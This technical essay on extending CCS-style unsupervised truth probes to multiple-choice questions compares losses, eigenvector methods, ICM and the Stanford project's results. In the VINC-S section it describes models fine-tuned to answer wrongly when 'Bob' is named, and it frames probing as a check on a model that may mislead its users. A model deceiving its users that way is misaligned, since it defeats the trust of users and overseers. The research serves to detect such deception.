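If Paris has a total of +4 and the other three cities have −4 each, Paris gets a probability of 0.999 and each other city gets 0.0003. The consistency term is always 0, so training minimises only the confidence term. A probe can no longer reject every option, and giving them all the same probability, 0.25, produces the highest possible loss. The constant b has no effect, because adding the same number to every total leaves the probabilities unchanged. The loss still determines the probe's sign, because the reversed probe spreads its probability evenly over the three wrong cities, at a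 loss of 1.21 instead of almost 0.

This looks like a clean solution to all the problems so far, but it gives up too much. Take two questions on which some arbitrary direction gives the following totals:

- first question: 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0
- second question: 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3

The differences are small, so the softmax probabilities are all near 0.25. Multiplying the weights by 100 changes the totals to 30, 20, 10, 0 and 60, 50, 40, 30. The softmax then gives the first option of each question a probability of 0.99995, and the loss is almost 0. Scaling the weights works this way for nearly any direction, because it only requires one option in each question to score slightly higher than the others. Without a limit on the size of the weights, minimising the softmax loss therefore does not determine which direction to choose.

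Sigmoids don't allow this. After the multiplication, a constant of −25 gives the first question one high probability and three low ones, as required. But it gives the second question four high probabilities, which add up to 3.99 and produce a loss of 8.96. No other constant works for both questions, because it would have to give a score of 30 a high probability and a score of 50 a low one. Sigmoids require the chosen options on every question to score above one shared threshold and the rejected ones below it, whereas a softmax only requires each chosen option to score higher than the other options for the same question.

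A softmax probe therefore needs weights of fixed length, or fairly strong weight decay. It will then favour directions along which one option leads the others by a wide margin. With two options, the softmax probability is

p⁺ = σ(w·h̃⁺ − w·h̃⁻)

so it depends only on the difference between the two activations. CRC-TPC uses the same differences, so one might expect a softmax probe to give similarly uneven results.

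Ignoring what the options have in common can also be an advantage. In the example, every total in the second question is 0.3 higher than in the first. If the shift comes from the subject of the question, it has nothing to do with which option is right, and a softmax probe rightly treats the two questions as identical. A sigmoid probe has to find a direction free of such shifts. One compromise is to subtract the average of a question's four activations from each of them and keep the sigmoids. This removes the shift, but the probabilities still don't add up to 1 automatically. (For a pair, they would. The two activations would become exact opposites, and without a constant the consistency term would always be 0.)

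Sigmoids also provide a way to check the probe after training. If the probabilities of the options add up to about 1 on new questions, that is some evidence that the probe has found a feature that picks one option. If they add up to 0.1 or 2.5, something has gone wrong. Softmax can't provide this check because its probabilities always add up to 1.

### Other ways to reward confidence

The entropy-like term is one way to extend the confidence requirement from two answers to four, but there are others. Hänni, writing for a team that worked on extensions of CCS, describes a general recipe in which you list the relations that a concept should satisfy, turn each into an equation, and penalise violations. For some logical rules, Hänni could think of several equations and had no principled way to choose between them. The same problem arises for the rule that exactly one text is true.

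The original two-answer term is the square of the smaller probability. Using the square of the smallest of four probabilities doesn't work. The probabilities 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 add up to 1 and have a minimum of 0, so the loss would be 0 for a probe that gives one option a probability of 0 and doesn't distinguish between the other three. Farquhar and colleagues' symmetric version, which also rewards probabilities near 1, fails on the same example. Their reason for wanting symmetry also doesn't apply here, because a group contains one true text and three false ones.

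With two answers, the smaller probability is also the only one that isn't the largest. This suggests penalising every option except the largest:

confidence = sum of p_k² over all options except the most probable one

With two options, this is the original term. With four, being undecided and giving each option a probability of 0.25 produces a loss of 3 × 0.25² = 0.19. Rejecting every option with a probability of 0 produces a much larger loss of 1, so no special weight is necessary. If every option gets the same probability, the best value is 4/19, or 0.21, with a loss of 3/19, or 0.16. For j options, the best value is j/(j² + j − 1) and the loss is (j − 1)/(j² + j − 1), which give the familiar 0.4 and 0.2 when j is 2.

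But this version has a flaw that doesn't appear with two options. The loss rises as the probe eliminates wrong options and falls only when it settles on one. With four options, a probe that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 0.19. Narrowing them down to three equally likely options raises the loss to 0.22, and narrowing them down to two, with probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, raises it to 0.25.

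Adding up the probabilities before squaring fixes this:

confidence = (sum of p_k over all options except the most probable one)²

The loss is now 0.56 when the probe is undecided between four options, 0.44 between three and 0.25 between two, so it falls with each option eliminated. Rejecting every option still gives a loss of 1, and the term still reduces to the original with two options. The best constant probability is 0.16, which gives a loss of 0.36. Both versions are extrapolations from the two-answer formula, not taken from a paper. The second behaves better in these calculations, but arithmetic can't show which would work better on real activations.

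*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a different loss for a related task, in which a probe learns to put a list of items in order, such as countries by size. For a list of four, the probe gives each item four scores between 0 and 1. An item at level 3 should score 1, 1, 1 and 0. If each item has its own level, the first scores of all the items add up to 4, the second scores to 3, the third to 2 and the fourth to 1. The consistency term penalises departures from these totals. The requirement on the fourth scores, that exactly one item gets a 1, is the same as the constraint on a contrast group.

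Their confidence term adds up the smaller of s and 1 − s over all the scores s, so it treats 0 and 1 alike. If it were combined with the squared consistency term of the group loss, a probe undecided between four options would have a loss of 1, the same as a probe that rejected them all. A probe undecided between two would also have a loss of 1, so eliminating options would not reduce the loss until the probe favoured one of those left.

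Stoehr and colleagues also use a separate constant for each column of scores. This doesn't create the "always A" problem, because each constant belongs to a level and all items share it. A large constant can raise every item's score, but one item can score higher than another only if their activations differ.

### A single loss for "exactly one"

One can also avoid separate terms for consistency and confidence. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn a logical constraint into a loss by asking how likely it is to hold. Imagine deciding separately for each option whether it is true, using its probability p_k. The chance that exactly one option comes out true is

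P = p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) + … + p₄(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

and the loss is −log P. For the capital of France, the chance that only Paris comes out true is 0.982⁴, or 0.930. The other three cities add another 0.001, so the loss is −log 0.931, or 0.07.

The loss is 0 only when one probability is 1 and the others are 0, so it covers both requirements without a weight to tune. If the probe gives every option a probability of 0, P is 0 and the loss is infinite. The best constant output is 0.25 for each option, as it should be for a probe with no information. Xu and colleagues also prove that this is the only loss, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a list of reasonable conditions. For anyone who accepts the conditions, this answers Hänni's worry about arbitrary choices. The conditions also imply that logically equivalent constraints get the same loss.

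The table compares this loss with the unweighted group loss and the two versions that leave out the most probable option. The columns use different scales, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Probabilities for four options | Group loss | Squares of the rest | Squared sum of the rest | Exactly-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982, then 0.018 three times | 0.056 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
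| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 four times | 1.92 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 0 four times | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.018, then 0.982 three times | 3.87 | 5.79 | 7.79 | 6.97 |
| Best constant output | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

All four losses determine the sign (fifth row), but none can distinguish truth from other properties that pick out one option. The logarithm also makes the exactly-one loss sensitive to outliers. A question whose four options each get a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 5.5, compared with about 1 under the group loss, so a few unusual questions could have a large effect on a probe trained on several hundred.

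Xu and colleagues tested their loss on image classification, where most of the images had no labels. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, a network trained on the labels alone got 78.5 percent right. Adding the exactly-one loss on the unlabelled images raised this to 98.4 percent, while adding an entropy penalty instead raised it to 96.3 percent. Another method, which treated the network's own confident guesses as labels, lowered accuracy from 78.5 to 72.6 percent. With 1,000 labelled images, accuracy was 94.3 percent with labels alone, 98.8 percent with the exactly-one loss and 98.3 percent with the entropy penalty. The exactly-one loss therefore at least competes with an entropy penalty, though its lead was small. These results don't show that such a loss can find the right answers unaided. The extra loss made the network more decisive about the unlabelled images, but the labelled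 ones had already taught it roughly what each digit looks like. A CCS probe has no labelled examples to learn from.

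## Other routes: pairwise comparison, ranking and closed-form directions

A loss over the whole set of options is one way to use the relations between answers. Researchers have also ranked items on a scale, compared them two at a time, computed a direction directly from the activations, and applied logical rules to labels instead of activations. Most of these methods weren't designed for questions with exactly one right option out of four, so they need some adapting.

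### Ranking items instead of calling them true or false

Stoehr and colleagues developed contrast-consistent ranking to put items in order, such as countries by size. Their simplest version keeps the CCS loss and changes only the question. For each pair of items, the model reads a text asking whether the first ranks higher than the second, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A list of eight items gives 28 pairs, or 56 if both orders count, so a single list can supply a training set. But the number of texts grows with the square of the list's length, and the comparisons can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

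The other versions run the model once per item, on a text like "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank. The probe turns the activation at the blank into a score s between 0 and 1, and the loss compares the scores of different items. For the max-margin version, the loss for two items simplifies to

loss = max(0, 0.2 − |s_A − s_B|)

Two items must therefore score at least 0.2 apart, but either can score higher. The triplet version uses a third item, C, as a reference point and requires the distances of A and B from C to differ by at least 0.2. The ordinal-regression version, whose loss appeared earlier, uses the whole list and pushes each item onto its own level.

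These constraints are weak, because on a short list almost any direction that spreads the items out will satisfy the max-margin loss. The method therefore depends largely on the prompt to make size the main way in which the activations differ.

Stoehr and colleagues tested the method on two small models, DeBERTa base (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 small (124 million), and on the larger MPT-7B. Three of their six datasets, including Wikipedia lists of the tallest buildings and adjectives of increasing intensity, required general knowledge. The other three supplied the information in the prompt, such as product reviews to rank by how favourable they are. The triplet loss did best on the small models, where probing beat prompting by a wider gap than on MPT-7B.

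In these main tests, each probe was trained and scored on the same list. In a separate test with different lists for training and scoring, the unsupervised probes scored only slightly lower than supervised ones, and transfer worked best between similar lists.

The scoring is generous because it treats an order and its reverse as the same. If the scorer can reverse each list separately, a random order of five items gets 66 percent of pairs right on average, and a random order of four gets 69 percent. These are better baselines than 50 percent for judging pairwise accuracies.

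A ranking loss suits questions whose answers differ by degree. If four essays deserve 10, 7, 4 and 0 marks, the two essays in each of the six pairs differ in quality. Scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would rank the essays correctly and give a max-margin loss of 0.

The same loss penalises a truthful probe when one option is right and the others are equally wrong. An ideal probe gives Paris a score near 1 and London, Rome and Madrid scores near 0. The three pairs that include Paris have no loss, but each pair of wrong cities has the maximum loss of 0.2. The average is 0.1, half the loss of a probe that gives every option the same score. A probe that ordered the cities by population could reach 0. The triplet loss has the same problem and penalises 6 of its 12 comparisons. The ordinal version requires one city per level, but the three wrong cities would all sit on the bottom level.

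### Comparing options two at a time

Another option is to compare answers two at a time and choose the one that wins most often. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, tested the comparison step on newer models. Each of their texts presents two items as choice 1 and choice 2 and ends by naming one as, for example, the more coherent. Their probe, CRC-TPC, is the top principal component of the differences within contrast pairs.

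The tests covered four model families, from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, and six datasets on text quality and common sense. This label-free probe agreed with human judgements better than prompting did for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Within a family, a small model with a probe almost always beat much larger models with prompts. The prompting baseline was reasonably strong because it averaged over both orders of the two items.

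On MT-Bench, where human judges chose between two chatbot answers, supervised and unsupervised probes both reached an F1 score (which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found) of about 0.8. On the six main datasets, training with labels often improved the probes, especially for text quality. Maiya and colleagues suggest that judgements of text quality are subjective, so labels help the probe match a particular group of raters.

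A four-option question has six pairs, and each pair needs two texts, so pairwise comparison takes 12 texts where a contrast group takes four. With ten options it takes 90 instead of ten. Only three of the six pairs include the right option. The other three compare two wrong options, such as London and Rome as the capital of France, and CCS or CRC-TPC will search for a difference there too. In general, a fraction 2/k of the pairs among k options include the right one, so the share falls to a fifth with ten options.

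Those uninformative pairs needn't change the answer, since the right option can still win all three of its comparisons. They matter more in training, because the options in half the pairs don't differ in truth and the probe may learn some other difference between them. Removing these pairs would require knowing the answers.

### Adding requirements to CRC-TPC

CRC-TPC favours directions along which the scores of both texts vary a lot and move in opposite ways (negative covariance). A team from EleutherAI and elsewhere used this observation to build a more general method, VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision.

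Each part of the name is a term in the objective, with its own weight. Variance and negative covariance come from CRC-TPC, which gives them equal weight. Invariance penalises a direction if paraphrases of a statement get different scores along it. The supervision term is optional and rewards a large gap between the average scores of true and false statements in a labelled set.

All four terms are quadratic in the probe's weights, so they combine into a single matrix A, and the best direction is the unit vector w that maximises wᵀAw. This is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Standard software finds it in one calculation, without random starts. The opposite direction, −w, gives the same value, so the sign ambiguity remains.

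The results were disappointing. EleutherAI used 12 models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" appears. The probes were trained on easy questions with Alice and tested on harder questions with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for CRC-TPC and 0.63 for the plain difference between the average true and false activations, which needs labels. The 0.648 is also somewhat inflated, because it is the best result from a sweep over many combinations of weights.

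The best settings gave negative covariance no weight. Across all layers, this term made the probes worse, while variance helped and paraphrase invariance helped slightly at most. The team had not expected variance to help because there was no principled reason for it. They describe the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful" and note that the test was limited because the probes used activations at the answer token, where the fine-tuning hadn't trained the models to behave differently.

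VINC, the unsupervised version, is nevertheless the default probe in CCS-Lib, the software package by Laurito and colleagues, so anyone using the package to reproduce CCS has to select CCS explicitly.

### Sums and differences

Schouten and Bloem also compute the direction directly, but drop the variance terms and keep only the covariance. They start from two matrices, C and D. Each row of C is the sum of a pair's two centred activations, and each row of D is their difference. Along an ideal truth direction, the two texts in a pair have opposite scores, so the scores sum to zero and differ by twice the size of either one.

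A small sum means little if the scores themselves are small. The method therefore compares the variation in the sums with the variation in the original activations. With X for the matrix of all the centred activations from both sides, the equation is

(CᵀC − XᵀX) w = λw

and the best direction is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue λ. In terms of the scores s⁺ and s⁻ along a direction w, the quantity it minimises is

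sum of (s⁺ + s⁻)² − sum of [(s⁺)² + (s⁻)²] = 2 × sum of s⁺s⁻

A pair with scores 2 and −2 contributes −8, a pair with 2 and 0 contributes nothing, and a pair with 2 and 2 contributes +8. Starting from the difference matrix D gives the same directions in reverse order. The equations can't separate the best direction for classifying statements from the best direction for changing how the model treats them. Schouten and Bloem had hoped that sums and differences might yield these two directions.

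To see the advantage over CRC-TPC, suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 or −2 at random, independently for each text. The squared difference within a pair is always 4 for the first number and averages 8 for the second, so CRC-TPC selects the second, random number. The product s⁺s⁻ is always −1 for the first number and averages 0 for the second, so the eigenvalue method selects the first number, which encodes truth.

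The table shows results on Llama 2 7B, including a variant that uses the ratio of the variations instead of their difference. The CCS column gives the worst and best results from 30 random starts.

| Dataset and token | CCS, worst to best (%) | CRC-TPC (%) | Difference version (%) | Ratio version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, full stop | 92–92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| City locations, full stop | 98–99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
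| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92–93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48–94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer | 49–90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| RTE, full stop | 45–68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |
| COPA, answer | 51–68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |

In the first three rows, the eigenvalue method matches CCS, while CRC-TPC fails. Where CCS's result depends on its random start, the eigenvalue method scores between CCS's worst and best runs, so it removes the randomness but doesn't always improve the result. On RTE and COPA, it does little better than guessing.

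These results seem to conflict with those for VINC-S. Removing variance and keeping negative covariance helped on Llama 2, while the opposite helped on the models with Alice and Bob. However, Schouten and Bloem trained and tested on the same kind of question, whereas EleutherAI tested probes in a context where the model had learned to give wrong answers. Schouten and Bloem's setting is closer to an ordinary multiple-choice test, but the choice that worked there may not be best for a model that may be misleading its users.

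### When the first direction is not truth

An eigenvalue calculation returns a list of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two texts contrast along it. If the pairs differ in only one respect, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews. For SNLI, the eigenvalues decreased gradually, and in general they were more spread out on the datasets where CCS was unreliable. Users can check the eigenvalues without labels, so they can find out whether the pairs contain several competing differences before they trust a probe.

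Two eigenvalues stood out on COPA. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it tracked how unpleasant an answer was, the competing difference mentioned earlier. For the question of why a smoke alarm went off, "I burnt my dinner" scored 3.06 and "I lit a candle" scored −2.18. For the question of why a shirt shrank, "I poured bleach on it" scored 1.69 and "I put it in the dryer" scored −2.16. The unpleasant answer is the sensible one for the alarm but not for the shirt, so classifying by this direction gets one of the two questions wrong whichever sign is chosen.

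The second direction identified the right answer 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than the best of the 30 CCS probes, which reached 68 percent. So the model's activations did contain useful information about the answer, but another difference was more prominent. CRC-TPC showed a similar pattern on COPA, where its first component scored 54 percent and its second scored 71 percent.

The eigenvalues alone aren't enough to identify which direction represents truth. Eigenvalues of similar size are a warning sign, but a single large one could still correspond to another feature, such as pleasantness. If the competing feature is easy to recognise, it can be identified by reading the examples that score highest and lowest along the direction. Otherwise, a few labelled questions are necessary.

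Canavan and colleagues also tried combining the first 128 or 256 principal components instead of choosing one direction. One version adds them one at a time, reversing any component that disagrees with the current combination on more than half the examples. When the prompt asked about the correctness of political statements from a fact-checking site, only combinations of principal components gave answers that matched factual correctness more closely than they matched political leaning. These combinations weren't reliable on the other datasets.

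Schouten and Bloem also deliberately looked for several directions, which is how they found the separate directions for truth, country and negation in statements about cities. With four versions of each statement, the sum matrix adds all four activations, and the difference matrix stacks the differences for all six pairs. Truth, the presence of "not" and the country each change in four of the six pairs. This suggests a way to extend the method to four options.

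### From pairs to a contrast group

What follows is a derivation from the two-answer method, and nobody appears to have tested it. A contrast group has one text per option, and the direction w gives them scores s₁ to s_k. The differences between all the pairs are linked to the sum over the options by an identity:

sum over pairs of (s_i − s_j)² = k × (sum of s_i²) − (sum of s_i)²

For an ideal truth direction, the centred scores for Paris and the three wrong cities are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The left side is 3, because the three pairs that include Paris each contribute 1 and the other three contribute 0. On the right side, the squared scores sum to 0.75 and the scores sum to 0, which gives 4 × 0.75 − 0 = 3.

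Each text appears in k − 1 pairs. Subtracting its own variation that many times, as the two-answer method does once, leaves

contrast = sum of s_i² − (sum of s_i)²

The best direction has the largest total contrast over all questions. The contrast is large when the options' scores vary a lot but cancel out within each question. As before, this direction is an eigenvector, and with two options the formula reduces to the original method.

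The table applies this to four equally strong properties. An option with any one of them scores 1 higher than an option without it.

| Property | Sum of squared differences | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one option has it, as with truth | 3 | 0.75 |
| Each option has it half the time, independently | 3 on average | 0 on average |
| Exactly two options have it | 4 | 1 |
| All options or none have it, half the time each | 0 | −3 |

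The second row shows why the subtraction matters. CRC-TPC on all the pairwise differences would favour truth and an unrelated property like pleasantness equally, while the contrast favours truth. The row also shows why one shouldn't subtract each question's average activation beforehand. Doing so would make the scores cancel along every direction and turn the method back into CRC-TPC.

The third row shows that length has a higher contrast than truth if two options in every question are long and two are short. This is a weakness of the eigenvalue method, which uses the fact that the scores cancel but not the fact that exactly one option is right. The group loss of Zancaneli and colleagues does use the second fact, so it would penalise a probe that rated two options as true.

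Summing the cubes of the four options' scores along each leading direction can recover some of that information. For truth, the total is 0.75³ − 3 × 0.25³, or 0.375, and it becomes −0.375 if the direction has the wrong sign. For a property that splits the options two against two, the total is 0. A clearly positive average over many questions suggests that one option stands out at the top, while a clearly negative one suggests that the direction should be reversed. As with the group loss, a property such as being the shortest option would also pass this check, and one obviously wrong option per question could produce the wrong sign.

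Adding options also weakens the evidence from each pair. With two answers, the texts' scores along a perfect truth direction have a correlation of −1. With four, the correlation between any two options is only −1/3, and with ten it is −1/9. Real activations are noisy, so a method that relies on negative correlation will probably need more questions as the number of options grows.

### Consistent labels instead of consistent activations

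All these methods relate the answers to a single question, but answers to different questions can also be logically connected. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes extending the CCS loss to any set of related claims, each worded in several ways. The loss would measure how far the probe's probabilities are from the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. The requirement that exactly one option is right would be one of many such rules.

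Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the fine-tuning method that beat CCS in an earlier comparison, applies logical rules to labels instead of activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, give each candidate set of true/false labels for a dataset the score

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm computes the probability the model assigns to each example's label when shown all the other labelled examples. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) compares the sum to a pseudo-likelihood, which statisticians use as a substitute when the joint probability of all the values is too hard to compute. The weight α balances the two parts and was between 20 and 50 in the experiments.

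Labelling every example "true" would make the labels very predictable, so the second part penalises contradictions. For maths problems, two different answers to the same question can't both be true. This rule is weaker than the one for a contrast group because it also allows every answer to be false. With four different answers, it permits five patterns of labels instead of four.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. To avoid getting stuck early, it also sometimes keeps changes that lower the score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

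ICM scored 68 percent on preferences between chatbot responses, compared with 65.5 percent for training on labels from individual human annotators. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also tested ICM on guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. It scored 80 percent, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators scored 60 percent.

The method can also work at a larger scale. Using 5,000 pairs of responses labelled by ICM, the researchers trained a model to score the outputs of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and then trained the assistant to get high scores. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

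ICM can find only distinctions that are already prominent to the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. As expected, ICM did no better than guessing, because the task was described only as choosing the better poem, with no hint that the sun mattered.

Later work raises doubts about how much of the success comes from mutual predictability. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used a much simpler procedure, in which the model labels some examples, those labels go into the prompt for the next round, and a consistency rule corrects the labels between rounds. With prompting alone, the procedure closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy when prompted with correct labels. Prompting with randomly labeled examples still closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap, presumably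 because the examples show the model what the task is.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the test on common misconceptions leaked information about the correct labels. Its consistency rule required two answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers. The rule forces all four to get the same label, so a model that recognises one as false can label the other three correctly without judging them. ICM's 91 percent on this dataset is therefore not fully unsupervised, although dropping the rule lowered the score only moderately.

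They had trouble reproducing ICM as well. With the official code and the original settings, label accuracy on chatbot preferences rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent. Stopping at the peak would require knowing the correct labels. ICM is also slow, because checking each new label means running the model on all the existing ones. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors.

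For a maths problem with several proposed solutions, the consistency step in the simpler procedure marks the highest-scoring solution as true, along with any others that reach the same numerical answer, and marks the rest as false. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't rely on this step at test time, since a user may have only one answer to check. A multiple-choice question always supplies the alternatives, so the step is easy to apply there and amounts to picking the option with the highest score.

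In a further experiment, they trained a linear probe on activations using a criterion modelled on mutual predictability. The probe did about as well as CCS, and both were often close to a supervised probe. They think this is because predicting each label from the others favours directions that separate the two groups by a wide margin, much as the confidence term does in CCS.

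## What tests on multiple-choice questions found

The 2023 Stanford course project by Zancaneli and colleagues appears to contain the only published test that trained CCS on all the options of a question at once. Most of that test's results are no better than guessing.

### The Stanford results

The project used four datasets. RACE has nearly 100,000 reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese middle and high schools. ARC has 7,787 science questions written for standardised tests. SWAG and Cosmos QA test common sense about everyday situations. Almost all the questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25 percent right.

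Most experiments used 1,000 questions, 750 for training and 250 for testing, and kept the probe with the lowest loss from ten random starts. For comparison, Zancaneli and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard supervised classifier, using the same activations and the correct labels.

They began with GPT-2, where CCS averaged 23.3 percent over the four datasets and the supervised classifier 26.8 percent. They then tried five more models on RACE and ARC. Their computing set-up couldn't run several of the large models that Burns and colleagues had used, so they ran smaller versions of some.

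| Model | RACE, CCS (%) | RACE, supervised (%) | ARC, CCS (%) | ARC, supervised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 27.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 22.8 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 24.4 |
| RoBERTa | 26.4 | 33.2 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| DistilBERT | 29.6 | 26.4 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| DeBERTa | 32.0 | 43.6 | 24.0 | 43.6 |
| UnifiedQA (small T5) | 20.4 | 24.4 | 25.2 | 28.0 |
| Mean | 25.9 | 29.6 | 25.5 | 29.5 |

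CCS looked most promising with DeBERTa on RACE, where its accuracy was 32.0 percent. With 5,000 questions instead of 1,000, its accuracy fell to 27.6 percent, while the supervised classifier's rose to 51.2 percent. CCS did no better on four models that already had extra training on one of the datasets, with accuracies from 22.8 to 29.2 percent.

Next, Zancaneli and colleagues varied the weights of the two loss terms for three combinations of model and dataset. The consistency weight was 1 except in the last row.

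| Confidence weight | DeBERTa on RACE, CCS (%) | DeBERTa on RACE, supervised (%) | T5 on Cosmos QA, CCS (%) | DistilBERT on RACE, CCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| 0.8 | 28.8 | 46.8 | 28.0 | 27.2 |
| 0.5 | 33.2 | 42.4 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| 0.3 | 35.6 | 45.6 | 27.6 | 24.8 |
| 0 | 20.4 | 43.2 | 20.8 | 23.2 |
| 1 (consistency 0.8) | 24.4 | 39.2 | 25.2 | 24.4 |

With DeBERTa and a confidence weight of 0.3, accuracy was 31.6 percent with one random start, 34.6 with five, 35.6 with ten, 26.4 with 15 and 36.2 with 25. The last figure is the highest that multi-option CCS reached in the project. With 25 starts, accuracy was 36.2 percent at a learning rate of 0.001 and 28.4 percent at both 0.0001 and 0.01.

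The alternative, which uses a separate contrast pair for each option, got 29.6 percent. The group loss got 36.2 percent, but Zancaneli and colleagues reached that figure after trying many settings, and they report only one result for the alternative. The fairer comparison is with the 32.0 percent that the group loss got before tuning, a difference of only six questions out of 250.

The project's abstract gives a different headline accuracy, 43.6 percent, but in the tables this number appears only for the supervised classifier. A closing comparison with older reading systems lists 43.2 percent as the best CCS result, which also appears only as a supervised result. The comparison describes CCS as roughly matching the Stanford Attentive Reader, an earlier neural network that scored 43.3 percent on RACE. With the correct figure of 36.2 percent, CCS is seven points behind.

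### How much of this is noise?

A score on 250 questions is imprecise. For a probe that guesses among four options, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250) = 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. Such a probe would score between about 20 and 30 percent in 19 tests out of 20. Of the 12 CCS results in the first table, only DeBERTa on RACE lies outside that range. The other 11 average 25.1 percent.

Zancaneli and colleagues say that each figure is the mean of two runs, which would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points if the runs used different test questions. But nearly every accuracy they report for 1,000 questions equals a whole number of right answers out of 250. The mean of two different runs would fall halfway between two whole numbers about half the time, so most of the figures probably come from a single set of 250 answers.

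The supervised results give another measure of the noise. Logistic regression doesn't use the CCS loss, so the loss weights can't affect it, but its accuracy on DeBERTa still ranged from 39.2 to 46.8 percent as they changed. CCS accuracy varied by a similar amount, from 28.8 to 35.6 percent, across the four non-zero confidence weights above the last row of the table. The improvement from 32.0 to 35.6 percent that led to the choice of 0.3 is nine more right answers out of 250.

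The learning rate results are also inconsistent. The project's default rate was 0.01, so the run with 25 starts should match the 28.4 percent reported for that rate. Instead, both its result and the supervised accuracy reported next to it match those for 0.001. Either the stated default is wrong for that run, or the same settings gave results eight percentage points apart.

Even so, DeBERTa's results on RACE are probably not pure luck. Six of the 13 scores are above 30 percent, which a probe guessing at random would rarely reach. The larger experiment's 27.6 percent, measured on 1,250 test questions, is about two standard errors above guessing. A true accuracy of around 30 percent would fit most of these figures.

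That still doesn't show that training improved the probe, because an untrained probe could also beat 25 percent. Suppose the right option stands out so clearly that every direction ranks it either first or last. A random direction would rank it first half the time, so random probes would average 50 percent. With noisier activations, their average would be between 25 and 50 percent. The project didn't test random probes, so this baseline is unknown for DeBERTa.

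### Choosing settings by labelled accuracy

Zancaneli and colleagues chose the datasets, the model, the confidence weight, the number of starts and the learning rate one after another, mostly by keeping whatever had the highest accuracy on the test questions. This inflates the final accuracy, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to chance. Their tables contain 44 different results for multi-option CCS. If 44 probes answered at random, each on a separate set of 250 questions, the best would score about 31 percent on average.

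The weight of 0.3 may have performed best by luck, since the best weight on the other two combinations in the table was 1.

Selecting settings this way also undermines the claim that the method is unsupervised. The loss uses no labels, but someone with only unlabeled questions could not find out that 0.3 beats 0.8 or that 0.001 beats 0.01. Some of these choices could be made without labels. More starts are never worse if the lowest loss is a good guide to accuracy, though the drop to 26.4 percent with 15 starts suggests that it isn't, or that the noise is large. The confidence weight is harder to choose without labels, because reducing it automatically lowers the loss.

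Other projects have the same problem. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* used labels to set the balance in its loss. It suggests instead estimating the balance from statistics of the data, finding one value that works across datasets, or using a few labelled examples. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer at which CCS did best on ordinary maths problems and kept it for altered versions of those problems. This still requires labels, but it avoids choosing a new layer for each test.

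A few labelled questions are often available, and using them is fine if they are separate from the test questions. The method then needs a few labels, so the fair comparison is with a supervised probe trained on the same questions.

### Weak models, a weak loss or weak inputs

CCS might have done badly because the models couldn't answer the questions, because the loss failed to find an answer that the models did represent, or because the texts didn't get the models to evaluate the options. Zancaneli and colleagues favour the first explanation, saying that the datasets were hard for the small models they used.

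For most of the models, the supervised results fit this. A classifier trained with the correct labels reached 25.2 percent accuracy on RACE with GPT-2's activations and 24.8 percent with GPT-2 Large's. If labels don't help, a better label-free loss is unlikely to help either. But the project didn't measure how often the models' own output was correct. A low supervised score can also come from badly constructed inputs or too few training questions.

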